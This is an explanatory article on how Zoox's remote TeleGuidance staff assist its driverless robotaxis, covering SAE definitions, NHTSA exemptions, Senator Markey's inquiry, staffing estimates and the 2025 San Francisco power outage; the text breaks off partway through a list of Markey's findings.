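# Zoox TeleGuidance: how remote staff help the company's robotaxis

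## What is TeleGuidance, and why does a driverless car need it?

TeleGuidance is the system people use to remotely help the driverless vehicles of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. When a vehicle's driving software needs more input, it sends a request to a "tactician," a Zoox employee at an operations center. The tactician views the scene and offers guidance, such as a path around an obstacle, and the software determines whether and how to follow it.

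Zoox described the system this way in its letter of March 3, 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, one of seven company replies to his questions about remote staff. Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, wrote that the tacticians all work in the United States and do not "tele-drive" the vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and waives federal vehicle safety standards, gave a similar but shorter description when it exempted Zoox's vehicles from some of those standards in August 2025. NHTSA (2025) took that description from Zoox's application, so both accounts come from the company.

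Maxwell (2026), in *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*, describes an example from the report on a July 2026 recall. A Zoox vehicle entered a fire scene thick with smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A Zoox employee then gave it remote guidance, and it reversed out safely.

### A vehicle with no driver's seat

Zoox designed its vehicle as a robotaxi from the start. Four passengers sit in two rows that face each other, and the vehicle can travel in either direction without turning around. It has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat. Its competitor Waymo uses Jaguar SUVs that were designed for human drivers, so an employee who reaches a stuck one can get in and drive it away.

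Nobody can do that with a Zoox. Aicha Evans, the company's chief executive, said in 2024 that a vehicle needs a tow if remote help cannot free it. By August 2025 there was at least one other option, because NHTSA allowed Zoox's staff to move a vehicle by remote control for recovery and other short field operations. Zoox calls this "Rovebot operation". A tactician can start work without travelling to the vehicle, whereas a tow truck or field crew takes time to arrive, and in the meantime the vehicle may be blocking a street with passengers inside.

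*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement among researchers and practitioners that current automated systems cannot handle every traffic situation that a human driver can. It describes remote help as a way to bridge that gap. Zoox says its vehicles can operate fully without a connection to TeleGuidance and can pull over by themselves when necessary. These positions are compatible because a vehicle may be able to stop safely but not finish its trip. For example, a vehicle that stops at a confusing construction site avoids a crash, but its passengers have not reached their destination.

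### The standard vocabulary

Most of the technical terms in this field come from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. Use of the document is voluntary, but its definitions carry regulatory weight for Zoox because NHTSA adopted several of them in its 2025 letter.

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers, and signaling to other road users. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform this entire task on a sustained basis, even if only in certain places or conditions.

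SAE International sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5 and uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for Levels 3 and above. A Level 3 system may rely on a person being ready to take over. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, within the conditions it was designed for. Zoox's description of its vehicle fits Level 4.

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle might leave the traffic lanes first or stop in its current path. A vehicle stopped in a live lane can therefore meet the definition, which is one reason remote help is still useful for vehicles that can reach this state.

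The standard defines remote assistance as a person elsewhere providing "information or advice to an ADS-equipped vehicle in driverless operation". It is meant to let the trip continue when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In one example from SAE International, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognizes an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around road construction. The ADS performs the complete dynamic driving task throughout.

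In remote driving, a person who is not in a driver's seat performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. The remote driver can override the automated driving system's steering and speed.

The construction site example is close to the boundary between assistance and driving. Planning maneuvers is part of the dynamic driving task, so a person who draws a path for the vehicle may seem to be doing some of the driving. SAE International still classes this as assistance, because the ADS drives the vehicle along that path. Shi and colleagues likewise look at how the vehicle's own system processes what the person sends. TeleGuidance's classification therefore depends on whether the ADS really can reject or alter a tactician's suggestion. Zoox says it can, because the ADS keeps final control over the vehicle's trajectory and would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is actually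 on the road.

SAE (2021) illustrated the difference between remote driving and remote assistance with a double-parked vehicle that blocks a lane, where the only way past is across a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. If a person at the fleet's operations center steers the automated vehicle around it with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the automated vehicle counts as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the automated vehicle makes the maneuver itself, that is remote assistance, and it counts as Level 4. But the full standard also describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure and then returns to its yard under a remote driver, so occasional remote driving after a safe stop does not by itself take a vehicle out of Level 4.

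Under J3016, a remote driver can be close to the vehicle. The definition covers anyone who can operate the vehicle without sitting at its built-in controls, whether that person is inside it, within sight of it or out of sight. One of the standard's examples is a driver who gets out near a parking space and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks, ready to let go if a dog runs into its path. Someone doing this from the back seat would also be a remote driver.

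Other bodies define remote driving differently. BSI (2023), the British standards organization, limits it to operation from beyond the line of sight, and several of the frameworks that Shi and colleagues reviewed require the remote driver to be outside the vehicle. The American definition applies to Zoox, so NHTSA treats Rovebot operation as remote driving. Zoox's statement to Markey that it does not tele-drive its robotaxis was about its tacticians, and does not mean that no Zoox employee ever drives a vehicle remotely.

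### Other names for similar jobs

Most of Zoox's competitors have comparable staff under different names. The table follows the companies' own replies to Markey from February and March 2026.

| Company | Name of the function | Name of the staff | Can these staff drive the vehicle remotely, according to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | TeleGuidance | TeleGuidance tacticians | No |
| Waymo | Remote Assistance | Remote Assistance agents | No, though a special team can prompt a stopped vehicle to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
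| Aurora (trucks) | Remote assistance | Remote assistance specialists | No |
| Motional | Remote Vehicle Assistance | RVA agents | No |
| May Mobility | Remote Assistance | Remote Assistance Agents | No |
| Nuro | Remote assistance | Remote assistants | No |
| Tesla | Remote assistance | Remote assistance operators | Yes, as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph |

Job titles don't reliably show what remote staff can do. Motional told Markey that it does not use "Remote Assistance Operators", but it described agents who approve the vehicle's proposed plan or suggest another path, which is much the same work that Zoox and Waymo describe. Tesla uses the usual term for people who can, in rare cases, take direct control. Aurora's specialists have nearly the same title, but *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that they can give information or advice and cannot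 drive a truck remotely. Waymo's tool for moving a vehicle slowly off the road falls between advice and remote driving, since a person sets the vehicle moving at a fixed steering angle. Waymo said that it had never used the tool outside training.

### From demonstration to paid rides

Remote help was part of Zoox's plans by 2018, years before the company carried the public. Before it did, Zoox faced a legal question about whether its vehicle met federal safety standards, which are written for vehicles with features that it lacks. Manufacturers normally certify that their own vehicles comply. Zoox did so, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification.

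NHTSA closed the investigation on August 4, 2025, when it granted Zoox a demonstration exemption. The agency described this as the first such exemption for vehicles built in the United States, and required Zoox to remove or cover any statement that its vehicles met the federal standards. The exemption covered Foster City and San Francisco, California, and Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. It ran for one year and barred Zoox from earning money from fares.

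Zoox then began offering free public rides on the Las Vegas Strip in 2025. That November it opened its San Francisco service, but only to people from a waitlist, whom it calls Zoox Explorers. According to The Robot Report, the first San Francisco service area covered most of three neighborhoods: SoMa, the Mission and the Design District. By spring 2026, Zoox had driven nearly two million autonomous miles and carried more than 350,000 riders, according to EV Magazine's *Zoox Robotaxi is Expanding in Las Vegas and San Francisco*.

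Charging for rides took longer than Zoox had hoped. In December 2025, the company expected to start in Las Vegas early in 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year, as Gerut (2025) reported in *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*. Zoox needed a different exemption that allowed commercial use. NHTSA published the application in March 2026, took public comments until April 10, and announced its approval on July 30.

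The commercial exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028. It took effect four days before the demonstration exemption was due to expire. NHTSA waived parts of eight standards, which cover windshield defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. It did so on the legal ground that full compliance would keep Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The agency also controls the pace of deployment through "Operational Authorizations" that it can update and expand as the automated driving system matures.

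After Zoox received federal permission, it was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides, Smart Cities Dive reported at the time. Zoox began with Nevada, announcing on August 5 that it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas the following week. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026) called this a first in the United States for vehicles without human controls. In September the company added rides to and from an airport (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*).

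In San Francisco, Zoox rides were still free in September, and the service was still closed to the general public in December. Maxwell reported on December 7 that Zoox had added eight neighborhoods, including the Sunset, the Richmond and Bayview, and now covered much of the city. The vehicles run from 7 am to 2 am daily. Riders in the expanded area must be Explorers, and Zoox has given no date for opening the service to everyone. In Santa Monica, Zoox began driving in November, carrying only employees, according to Hall (2026) in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*.

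Zoox says about one million people have now ridden in its vehicles, close to three times the figure from the spring. The size of its fleet is much less clear, because Maxwell's account of the December 2026 expansion includes no vehicle count and the public figures are only upper limits. When the demonstration began, NHTSA limited Zoox to operating 50 vehicles at once until the company met certain reporting conditions. The commercial exemption allows up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Zoox's factory in Hayward, California, can reportedly build up to 10,000 vehicles a year, four times the exemption's annual limit.

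## What happens when a Zoox robotaxi asks for help?

A request for help starts with the vehicle's automated driving system (ADS). Zoox described the sequence in its letter to Markey:

1. The ADS meets a situation that it cannot settle and sends a request to a tactician.
2. The tactician uses a secure tool that shows what the vehicle's sensors pick up, including sound, and what the ADS plans to do next.
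3. The tactician sends back guidance, such as an assessment of the scene or a path to follow.
4. The ADS works out whether and how it can follow the guidance safely, given what is actually on the road.
5. The vehicle acts on the guidance, or does not.

The tool displays the planned action, so a tactician may sometimes only need to approve it. NHTSA allowed for this in its 2025 exemption letter, counting a remote assistant's "confirmation" as an input alongside assistance and guidance. May Mobility told Markey that its remote staff can approve a driving choice the vehicle has proposed or suggest a different one.

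### A construction zone

In September 2024 the New York Times described one request for help, in a passage that NextDraft's *Me and My RC* reproduces. A Zoox robotaxi comes to a construction zone it has not encountered before. A technician in the command center gets an alert, a short message in a small colored window at the side of the screen. The technician uses the mouse to draw a line across the screen, which the vehicle receives as a new route around the construction.

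The technician supplies only the route and does not drive the robotaxi by remote control, a possibility NextDraft's editor raised half in jest. The ADS still has to choose a speed, keep clear of the cones and yield to other traffic. If a worker steps onto the new path just after the technician sends it, the ADS has to detect the worker and brake, because the technician cannot apply the brakes.

A truck might also back into the gap and block the route. Zoox says the vehicle would not follow the line in that case, but the company did not tell Markey what the vehicle would do next. It could wait for the truck to move, send a second request or pull over. May Mobility was a little more specific, saying its software can reject, adjust or delay a suggested route.

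### What a tactician can and cannot do

Tacticians cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Zoox says they are not responsible for driving behavior and therefore never have to respond in real time to prevent a collision. A tactician looking at an outdated picture may send bad guidance, and Zoox relies on the ADS to reject it.

Remote staff can do more than make suggestions. Under the 2025 exemption, either the automated driving system or a remote assistant had to be able to sound a horn or other warning audible from at least 200 feet away. The assistant also had to be prepared to "initiate each Vehicle to stop, remain stopped, or pull over".

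Telling the vehicle to stop in this way is different from braking, as long as the ADS carries out the maneuver. Each passenger can also request a stop by pressing a "Pull Over" button on a touchscreen, and doing so does not make them a driver. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) warns that the vehicle may not pull over immediately and will do so only when it is safe. NHTSA's public wording does not make clear whether the ADS can similarly delay acting on a remote assistant's instruction to stop.

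### If the connection fails

Zoox says the ADS does not need TeleGuidance to keep driving or to pull over, so a vehicle that loses the connection on an ordinary street may be able to continue. But if it has already stopped to wait for guidance, it could stay there until the connection returns or someone arrives.

Zoox did not tell Markey how long a vehicle will drive without a connection before it pulls over, or how long it will wait for an answer. Other companies gave slightly more detail. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if a specialist never responds. A truck might pull off the freeway in that case. Waymo's vehicles look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection.

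Zoox has several operations centers and can transfer sessions from one to another during an emergency such as a fire.

Zoox's vehicles could drive without a connection, but the 2025 exemption allowed Zoox to operate them only while a remote assistant was ready to stop each one. An assistant cannot stop a vehicle that is out of contact. NHTSA did not ban every interruption, but it required Zoox to report any loss of connection with the fleet operations center lasting more than 15 seconds.

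### Security and records

The ADS communicates over a private wireless network that only authorized Zoox devices can join. Zoox encrypts the data sent between the vehicle and TeleGuidance, and staff need multi-factor authentication to access the system. Tacticians cannot see riders' personal information and are not allowed to take sensitive information out of the operations center or store it on their own devices.

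Zoox logs everything that tacticians send. The 2025 exemption also required Zoox to send NHTSA a monthly report listing every unplanned input from a remote assistant, with the time, place, weather, vehicle speed and software version. Zoox had to keep video of each event for at least four months.

A separate rule required Zoox to notify NHTSA within five business days if a vehicle stopped in a travel lane and could not proceed without outside help for more than two minutes. The two-minute threshold applied to reporting and was not a deadline for tacticians.

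### Does anyone watch between requests?

Zoox gave Markey two descriptions of TeleGuidance that are hard to reconcile. It wrote that TeleGuidance "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", and just after that, that tacticians are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request.

Both could be true if staff monitor the whole fleet, for instance by noticing which vehicles have stopped, but don't follow how each vehicle is driving. Being in the loop would then mean taking part in a particular vehicle's decision.

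NHTSA required more than this kind of fleet tracking in condition 7 of the 2025 exemption. Whenever vehicles were operating, a trained remote assistant had to be on duty, attentive "at all times" and ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over if needed. In its summary of Zoox's application, the agency also wrote that remote assistants would monitor the operation "to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". Under these rules, assistants have a safety duty even when no vehicle is requesting help.

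The condition would add little if assistants learned of problems only from the ADS, because an ADS that has recognized a problem can usually stop by itself. Human attention is most useful when the software has missed something. In July 2026, for example, Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly during active emergencies (Carrier Management, 2026). The 2025 exemption did not allow the vehicles to operate in heavy smoke, but a vehicle that fails to detect smoke will not stop or request help because of it. In the incident that led to the recall, the vehicle received remote guidance only after it had driven into the fire scene and stopped.

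It is not public whether tacticians watch live video from vehicles that have not requested help. Several lines of NHTSA's letter are redacted directly after it introduces the remote assistants, as is all of condition 8. The unredacted text shows that "not in the loop" fairly describes who makes the driving decisions, but the phrase is misleading if readers take it to mean that nobody has to pay attention.

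MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, advises companies to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it is not. Condition 7 is consistent with that advice.

### How passengers and first responders reach staff

People in or near the vehicle can also contact Zoox, whether or not the ADS has sent a request. Passengers can press an Emergency Call Button above each row of seats, use the touchscreen, or call or text. In Las Vegas and San Francisco, they can also use the app. All of these reach a team called Zoox Support, whose staff can talk to the passengers, request that the vehicle pull over and contact 911. The Emergency Call Button does not call 911 directly.

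If a passenger presses "Pull Over", Zoox Support confirms the request over the vehicle's speakers and later helps open the doors. If the vehicle stops unexpectedly, Zoox tells passengers to stay seated with their seatbelts on until it moves again or Zoox Support contacts them. In an emergency, passengers who cannot reach anyone can open the doors with a manual handle.

Zoox Support appears to be separate from TeleGuidance. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) lists "teleguidance" and "customer support" as different parts of the company's daily operations. Zoox Support can also watch and listen to the cabin when needed. The manual does not explain whether a support agent's request to pull over goes straight to the vehicle or passes through a tactician.

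Police officers and firefighters have their own phone line. They can also talk to a remote operator through a two-way audio system on the doors, and if the door button shows the word HELP in white, pressing it starts a call. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) describes what the operator can do for them:

- open the doors
- unlock the compartment that holds the registration and insurance papers
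- check the state of the batteries during a fire
- play recorded messages outside the vehicle, including a warning that it is about to move
- switch off autonomous mode.

The last of these matters most to first responders working close to the vehicle, who cannot switch off autonomous mode themselves. Only a remote operator or a Zoox employee at the scene can do that. Lights on the vehicle are green while the mode is active, but Zoox still asks responders to call and confirm that the mode is off before they tow the vehicle or force a door.

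Switching off the automation gives a remote operator much more control than offering guidance that the ADS can reject, though it is still not driving. Zoox's plan calls these staff "remote operators" throughout and does not say whether they are TeleGuidance tacticians. If they are, Zoox left out one of the tacticians' more important powers when it described them to Markey.

### Rovebot operation

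Sometimes guidance is not enough, and someone has to move the vehicle. Condition 6 of the 2025 exemption permitted remote driving only for "vehicle recovery, repositioning, or other short-duration field operations", which Zoox calls Rovebot operation. The next lines are redacted, so any further limits NHTSA set there, such as on speed or distance, are not public.

Condition 10 is the best indication of who does this work. While vehicles were operating, fleet operations personnel had to be available to go to any vehicle's location and be able to take control of it under condition 6 to move it somewhere safe. NHTSA named these employees separately from remote assistants in its training rules for both groups.

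An employee most likely travels to the stuck vehicle and drives it from close by, which still counts as remote driving under SAE's definition. The public text does not rule out Rovebot operation from a distant operations center, but the words "field operations" make that reading less natural.

Zoox's instructions allow first responders to move a vehicle with push bumpers if no Zoox employee is at the scene to help, although this may damage its sensors. This, too, suggests that an employee at the scene has a better way to move it.

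A vehicle that cannot move under its own power needs a tow. Towing it with its wheels on the ground would cause significant damage, and Zoox's staff at the scene cannot release the electronic parking brake. The crew therefore has to put skates under all four wheels and winch the 5,842-pound vehicle onto a flatbed truck.

If field staff operate Rovebot, that would be consistent with Zoox's statement that its tacticians never tele-drive. Markey had asked whether companies ever allow their remote assistance operators to tele-drive, so Zoox answered his question, but it did not fully describe remote control at the company. In the same letter, Zoox noted that the exemption expressly permitted it to use TeleGuidance but did not mention that the exemption also permitted remote driving.

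According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), which covers Zoox's application for the commercial exemption, the vehicle has no brake pedal because Zoox designed it never to be operated by a human driver. That holds for trips with passengers but not for every movement, since condition 10 of the earlier exemption referred to moving vehicles in a "manual mode".

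### The rules since July 2026

The 2025 exemption and its conditions expired in August 2026, and the commercial exemption has its own terms. The law firm Baker Donelson summarized the main ones in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, and Carrier Management reported some others. The table compares these terms with the public text of the earlier letter.

| Subject | Demonstration exemption, August 2025 | Commercial exemption, July 2026 |
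|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants | One must be on duty, attentive and ready to stop each vehicle | Trained assistants must be available at all times |
| Location of remote staff | No rule in the public text | United States only |
| Remote driving | Only for recovery, repositioning and other short field operations | Neither source mentions it |
| Field staff | Must be available to reach any vehicle and move it | Neither source mentions them |
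| Bad weather | No operation | No operation |
| Monthly reports | Include remote inputs, disengagements of the ADS and lost connections | Include disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations |
| NHTSA's power to intervene | Can change, suspend or revoke permission | The same, plus a "kill switch" to take all vehicles out of operation if there is an imminent safety risk |

The requirement for remote assistants carried over in some form, but it is less clear whether NHTSA kept the stricter wording of condition 7, since an assistant can be available without watching anything. The location rule is new but changes little for Zoox, whose tacticians already worked in the United States.

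It is still unclear whether Rovebot operation carried over. The need for it remains, because the vehicle still has no driver's seat and can get stuck in traffic. NHTSA requires Zoox to report inappropriate stops on roads, according to a Reuters article published by Carrier Management, so the agency evidently expects some.

The details may also change during the two-year exemption, because NHTSA (2026) can update its Operational Authorizations. In its March 2026 notice, the agency said it would publish any letters that change such terms. Any rule on who may drive a Zoox vehicle remotely, and from where, would most likely appear in those letters.

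## How many people does it take, and how often do they step in?

Zoox has not published either number. Senator Markey asked seven companies how many remote staff they had at each location and how often those staff took part in a trip. In its letter of March 3, 2026, Zoox gave no headcount or rate of requests and named no cities. None of the seven disclosed a rate, and only Waymo said how many people it had on duty.

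The closest public evidence on Zoox comes from California. Companies that give more than 300 rides a quarter there must report "stoppage events", according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. The commission, which receives the reports, defines these events as stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the filings, lists 935 rows in Zoox's file of driverless stoppages for April to June 2026. Zoox reported about 36,500 trips in California in those months, or roughly 39 per row.

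That is not a request rate, because two rows may describe the same event and the filings leave out Las Vegas. The file also omits requests that a tactician answers within two minutes, and it may include vehicles that were stuck in traffic and needed no help.

### What Zoox says about its tacticians

Zoox told Markey much more about who its tacticians are than about how many it has. They all work in the United States. Before Zoox hires them, they must have a valid driver's license and pass a driving record check, a background check and a drug screening. They must also show good computer and communication skills. Zoox fires tacticians who break its rules against being under the influence of drugs or alcohol.

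Zoox says its training meets the California Department of Motor Vehicles' requirements and follows SAE International's recommendations for remote assistants. Tacticians get more training when Zoox changes their tools or expands its service area. The company tests and audits their work, and supervisors watch it live and give advice.

Some of the other companies were more specific in their replies to Markey. Motional's training takes about 60 days. Waymo gives random drug and alcohol tests to 45% of its agents every three months. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. Zoox mentioned regular breaks and lunch periods, but not shift length, training length or random testing.

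NHTSA's 2025 exemption required remote assistants to receive training in passenger safety and emergencies, and required Zoox to monitor their performance at least as often as its application described. That frequency is not public, because NHTSA withheld all the attachments to Zoox's request as confidential business information.

Zoox also tracks how busy its tacticians are across all its centers. When demand is too high, it can bring in more tacticians, transfer sessions to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders.

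### What determines the number of staff

A simple formula gives the number of operators a service needs on duty:

**operators needed = (vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × minutes per request) ÷ (60 × share of time an operator should be busy)**

The top line is the minutes of work that arrive each hour, and the bottom line is the minutes of work one operator can take on in that time. "Vehicles" means vehicles in service, since parked vehicles rarely need help. The busy share has to be well below 100% because requests arrive unevenly, and if all the operators are always busy, nobody is free to help the next vehicle.

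This example uses invented numbers, not Zoox's. A company has 100 vehicles in service. Each makes 2 requests an hour, and each request takes an operator 1.5 minutes, which adds up to 300 minutes of work an hour. If operators should be busy half the time, each can handle 30 minutes of work an hour, so the company needs 10 operators, or one for every 10 vehicles in service.

The number of operators a company employs can be three or more times the number on duty at once. Zoox's San Francisco service runs 19 hours a day, or 133 hours a week. To keep 10 operators on duty for those hours, a company would need at least 34 operators working 40 hours a week, before allowing for breaks and holidays.

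Now suppose all 100 vehicles request help at once. The 10 operators clear the first 10 vehicles after 1.5 minutes, the next 10 after 3 minutes, and the last 10 after 15 minutes. Ninety vehicles wait longer than two minutes, even though 10 operators are more than enough for an ordinary hour.

Even that assumes each vehicle requests help only once. Working without a pause, the 10 operators can answer 400 requests an hour, or four per vehicle. If the vehicles send requests more often than that, the operators fall behind and stay behind until the rate drops.

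During busy periods, Zoox can take robotaxis out of service, which reduces the number of vehicles in the formula, or call in tacticians, which adds operators. It can also transfer sessions to another center, but that helps only if the other center has people free, so it does little when every vehicle in a city has the same problem.

Over the longer term, the rate of requests matters most for staffing. Zoox's monthly trips in California rose from 5,476 in January 2026 to 13,386 in June, according to Platform Aeronaut, and its vehicle miles more than doubled. Unless requests became rarer or shorter, tacticians' work would have grown about as fast.

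### The San Francisco power outage

Such a surge happened on December 20, 2025, when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer.

In a filing with the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that its vehicles had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and agents took longer to reply. Some vehicles waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

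Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the area affected by the outage and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The vehicle drove on by itself after over 96% of those stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and for congestion the outage caused. It had declined to give the number of stalled vehicles at a hearing three weeks earlier, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported.

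In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency (SFMTA) identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold.

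SFMTA acknowledged that it is hard to separate the problems caused by the vehicles from those caused by the outage. It also believes its count is too low, because city staff put emergency work ahead of filing reports. Reports peaked from 6 to 8 pm. Waymo had stopped offering rides by then, but its vehicles still had to park or drive back to a depot.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so its vehicles have more context and make fewer requests. Waymo thus lowered the requests per vehicle in the formula instead of keeping hundreds of extra agents ready for a rare event.

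How Zoox's vehicles fared is unclear. The CPUC had asked Waymo whether other companies' vehicles stopped in the same way, but Waymo did not address that, and SFMTA identified only Waymo's vehicles. This is weak evidence that Zoox did better, because its limited San Francisco service was only a month old and probably had far fewer vehicles on the road.

Zoox did not say in its letter to Markey whether its vehicles also wait for confirmation at a dark signal. If they do, stalled vehicles could be harder for Zoox to clear than for Waymo in a similar outage. First responders moved some of the stalled Waymos themselves, but they cannot get into a Zoox and drive it away.

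### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo is the only company that has given enough figures for a comparison. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of February 17, 2026. The company had 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles a week.

The whole fleet has about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. With 70 agents on duty at all times, agents work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet drives about 340 miles for each of those hours.

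Neither figure measures how often the vehicles need help. The first includes vehicles that are charging or parked, and Waymo did not say how many are usually in service. Both also count people who do other work. The 70 include a team that responds to collisions and arranges towing, and some requests only require an agent to check whether a vehicle is occupied or clean.

The larger problem is that Waymo did not say how busy its agents are or exactly how long a request takes. The table shows how much this matters, using invented values for those two quantities. Every row is consistent with 340 miles per agent-hour.

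| Time per request | Share of time agents are busy | Requests per agent-hour | Miles driven per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50% | 180 | about 2 |
| 1.5 minutes | 50% | 20 | 17 |
| 1.5 minutes | 5% | 2 | 170 |

The same number of staff could support vehicles that ask for help every two miles or every 170 miles, so staff numbers alone don't show how often people step in. But a low number of agents does show that people are not driving each vehicle, since 70 people could not drive a fleet of that size.

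Zoox probably has more tacticians on duty than it would need at Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per agent. The best public figure for Zoox's fleet is the 105 driverless robotaxis in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which would require two or three tacticians at that ratio. But Zoox has several centers to staff, and a small team has less spare capacity when many vehicles need help at once.

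In 2026 the California Legislature considered SB 1246, which would require at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles. If that applied to whole fleets, Zoox would need 35 people on duty for 105 vehicles, and Waymo would need 1,000 for the fleet it had in February. In the invented example above, the bill would raise the number of operators from 10 to 34. If all 100 vehicles requested help at once, the last would wait 4.5 minutes instead of 15. However, most of those operators would have little to do in an ordinary hour.

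### How many requests need an answer?

Even a published request rate would need interpretation. Waymo told Markey that its vehicles resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. The vehicles may request advice as a precaution even when they can confidently proceed. Waymo therefore argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the automated driving system performs.

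That is a fair objection to counting every request, but the subject can still be measured. Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan, and Waymo treated that as confidential too. The power outage shows why the proportion matters, because a vehicle waiting at an intersection needs a quick answer, unlike one that keeps driving after sending a request.

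Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially over time but gives no numbers. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped vehicles get around unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional attributed to better lane changing and other avoidance skills.

This is good evidence that Motional's vehicles improved at that task, but it does not show how much the total number of requests fell. If 90 of every 100 requests once concerned static obstacles and the other 10 stayed the same, a 6% share would mean that the total dropped to about 11. If other kinds of requests became more common, the total might not have dropped at all.

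Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, gave more detail in November 2023, shortly after it stopped its driverless service. It said its vehicles started a remote session about every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said they were under remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time on average in complex urban areas. He added that the vehicles resolved many of the sessions themselves before a person looked at them.

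Vogt's percentage is especially useful because it combines how often vehicles request help with how long each request takes. At 3%, operators who are busy half the time could each support about 17 vehicles in service. The 5% in the invented example gives 10 vehicles per operator. Cruise's numbers are now three years old and describe a different system, so they can't substitute for Zoox's.

### What NHTSA receives

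NHTSA has had much better data on Zoox than the public has. Condition 20 of the 2025 exemption required monthly reports on unplanned remote inputs, and condition 21 required the monthly mileage of each vehicle. NHTSA could use these to calculate the number of unplanned remote inputs per mile.

This would avoid much of Waymo's objection, since a request that the vehicle resolved before anyone answered would not count as an input. The reports also had to include start and end times where applicable. NHTSA could use these to estimate how long tacticians spent on each event, which is another part of the staffing formula.

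Condition 18 covered the more serious cases. Zoox had to report each time a vehicle stopped in a travel lane for more than two minutes and each time someone had to come and recover a vehicle from a travel lane. These reports would show how often remote guidance came too slowly or did not work.

NHTSA's current reporting requirements are less clear. The commercial exemption's rule on inappropriate stops resembles the old rule on stuck vehicles, though Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) gives no time limit. Neither that article nor Baker Donelson's summary mentions a requirement to report remote inputs. If NHTSA dropped that requirement, it may no longer be able to calculate how often tacticians step in.

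The monthly reports from the first exemption would answer much of this question for August 2025 to August 2026, but they are not among the nine supporting documents in the docket for NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* (2026). Zoox lets NHTSA publish the narratives in its crash reports, and it told Markey that they would include any role TeleGuidance played. These narratives cover only reportable crashes, so they leave out the ordinary requests that make up most of a tactician's work.

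## Does reliance on remote staff undermine the claims of autonomy and safety?

The debate often merges the question of whether the vehicle drives itself with the question of whether the service would work safely if nobody were available to help. Zoox's vehicles can drive themselves even if its service would not work safely without that help.

Zoox says its robotaxis drive themselves under SAE International's definition, because the automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole dynamic driving task even when it uses advice from remote staff.

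The service still needs people to help vehicles that have stopped safely but cannot continue. How much of its safety depends on those people remains in dispute.

### The Markey investigation

On February 3, 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Zoox and six other companies. His staff set out five main findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey:

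1. None of the companies disclosed how often remote staff intervene.
2. Only Waymo uses remote staff outside the United States. About half of its agents work in the Philippines.
3. Only Waymo has a substantial share of remote staff without a US driver's license.
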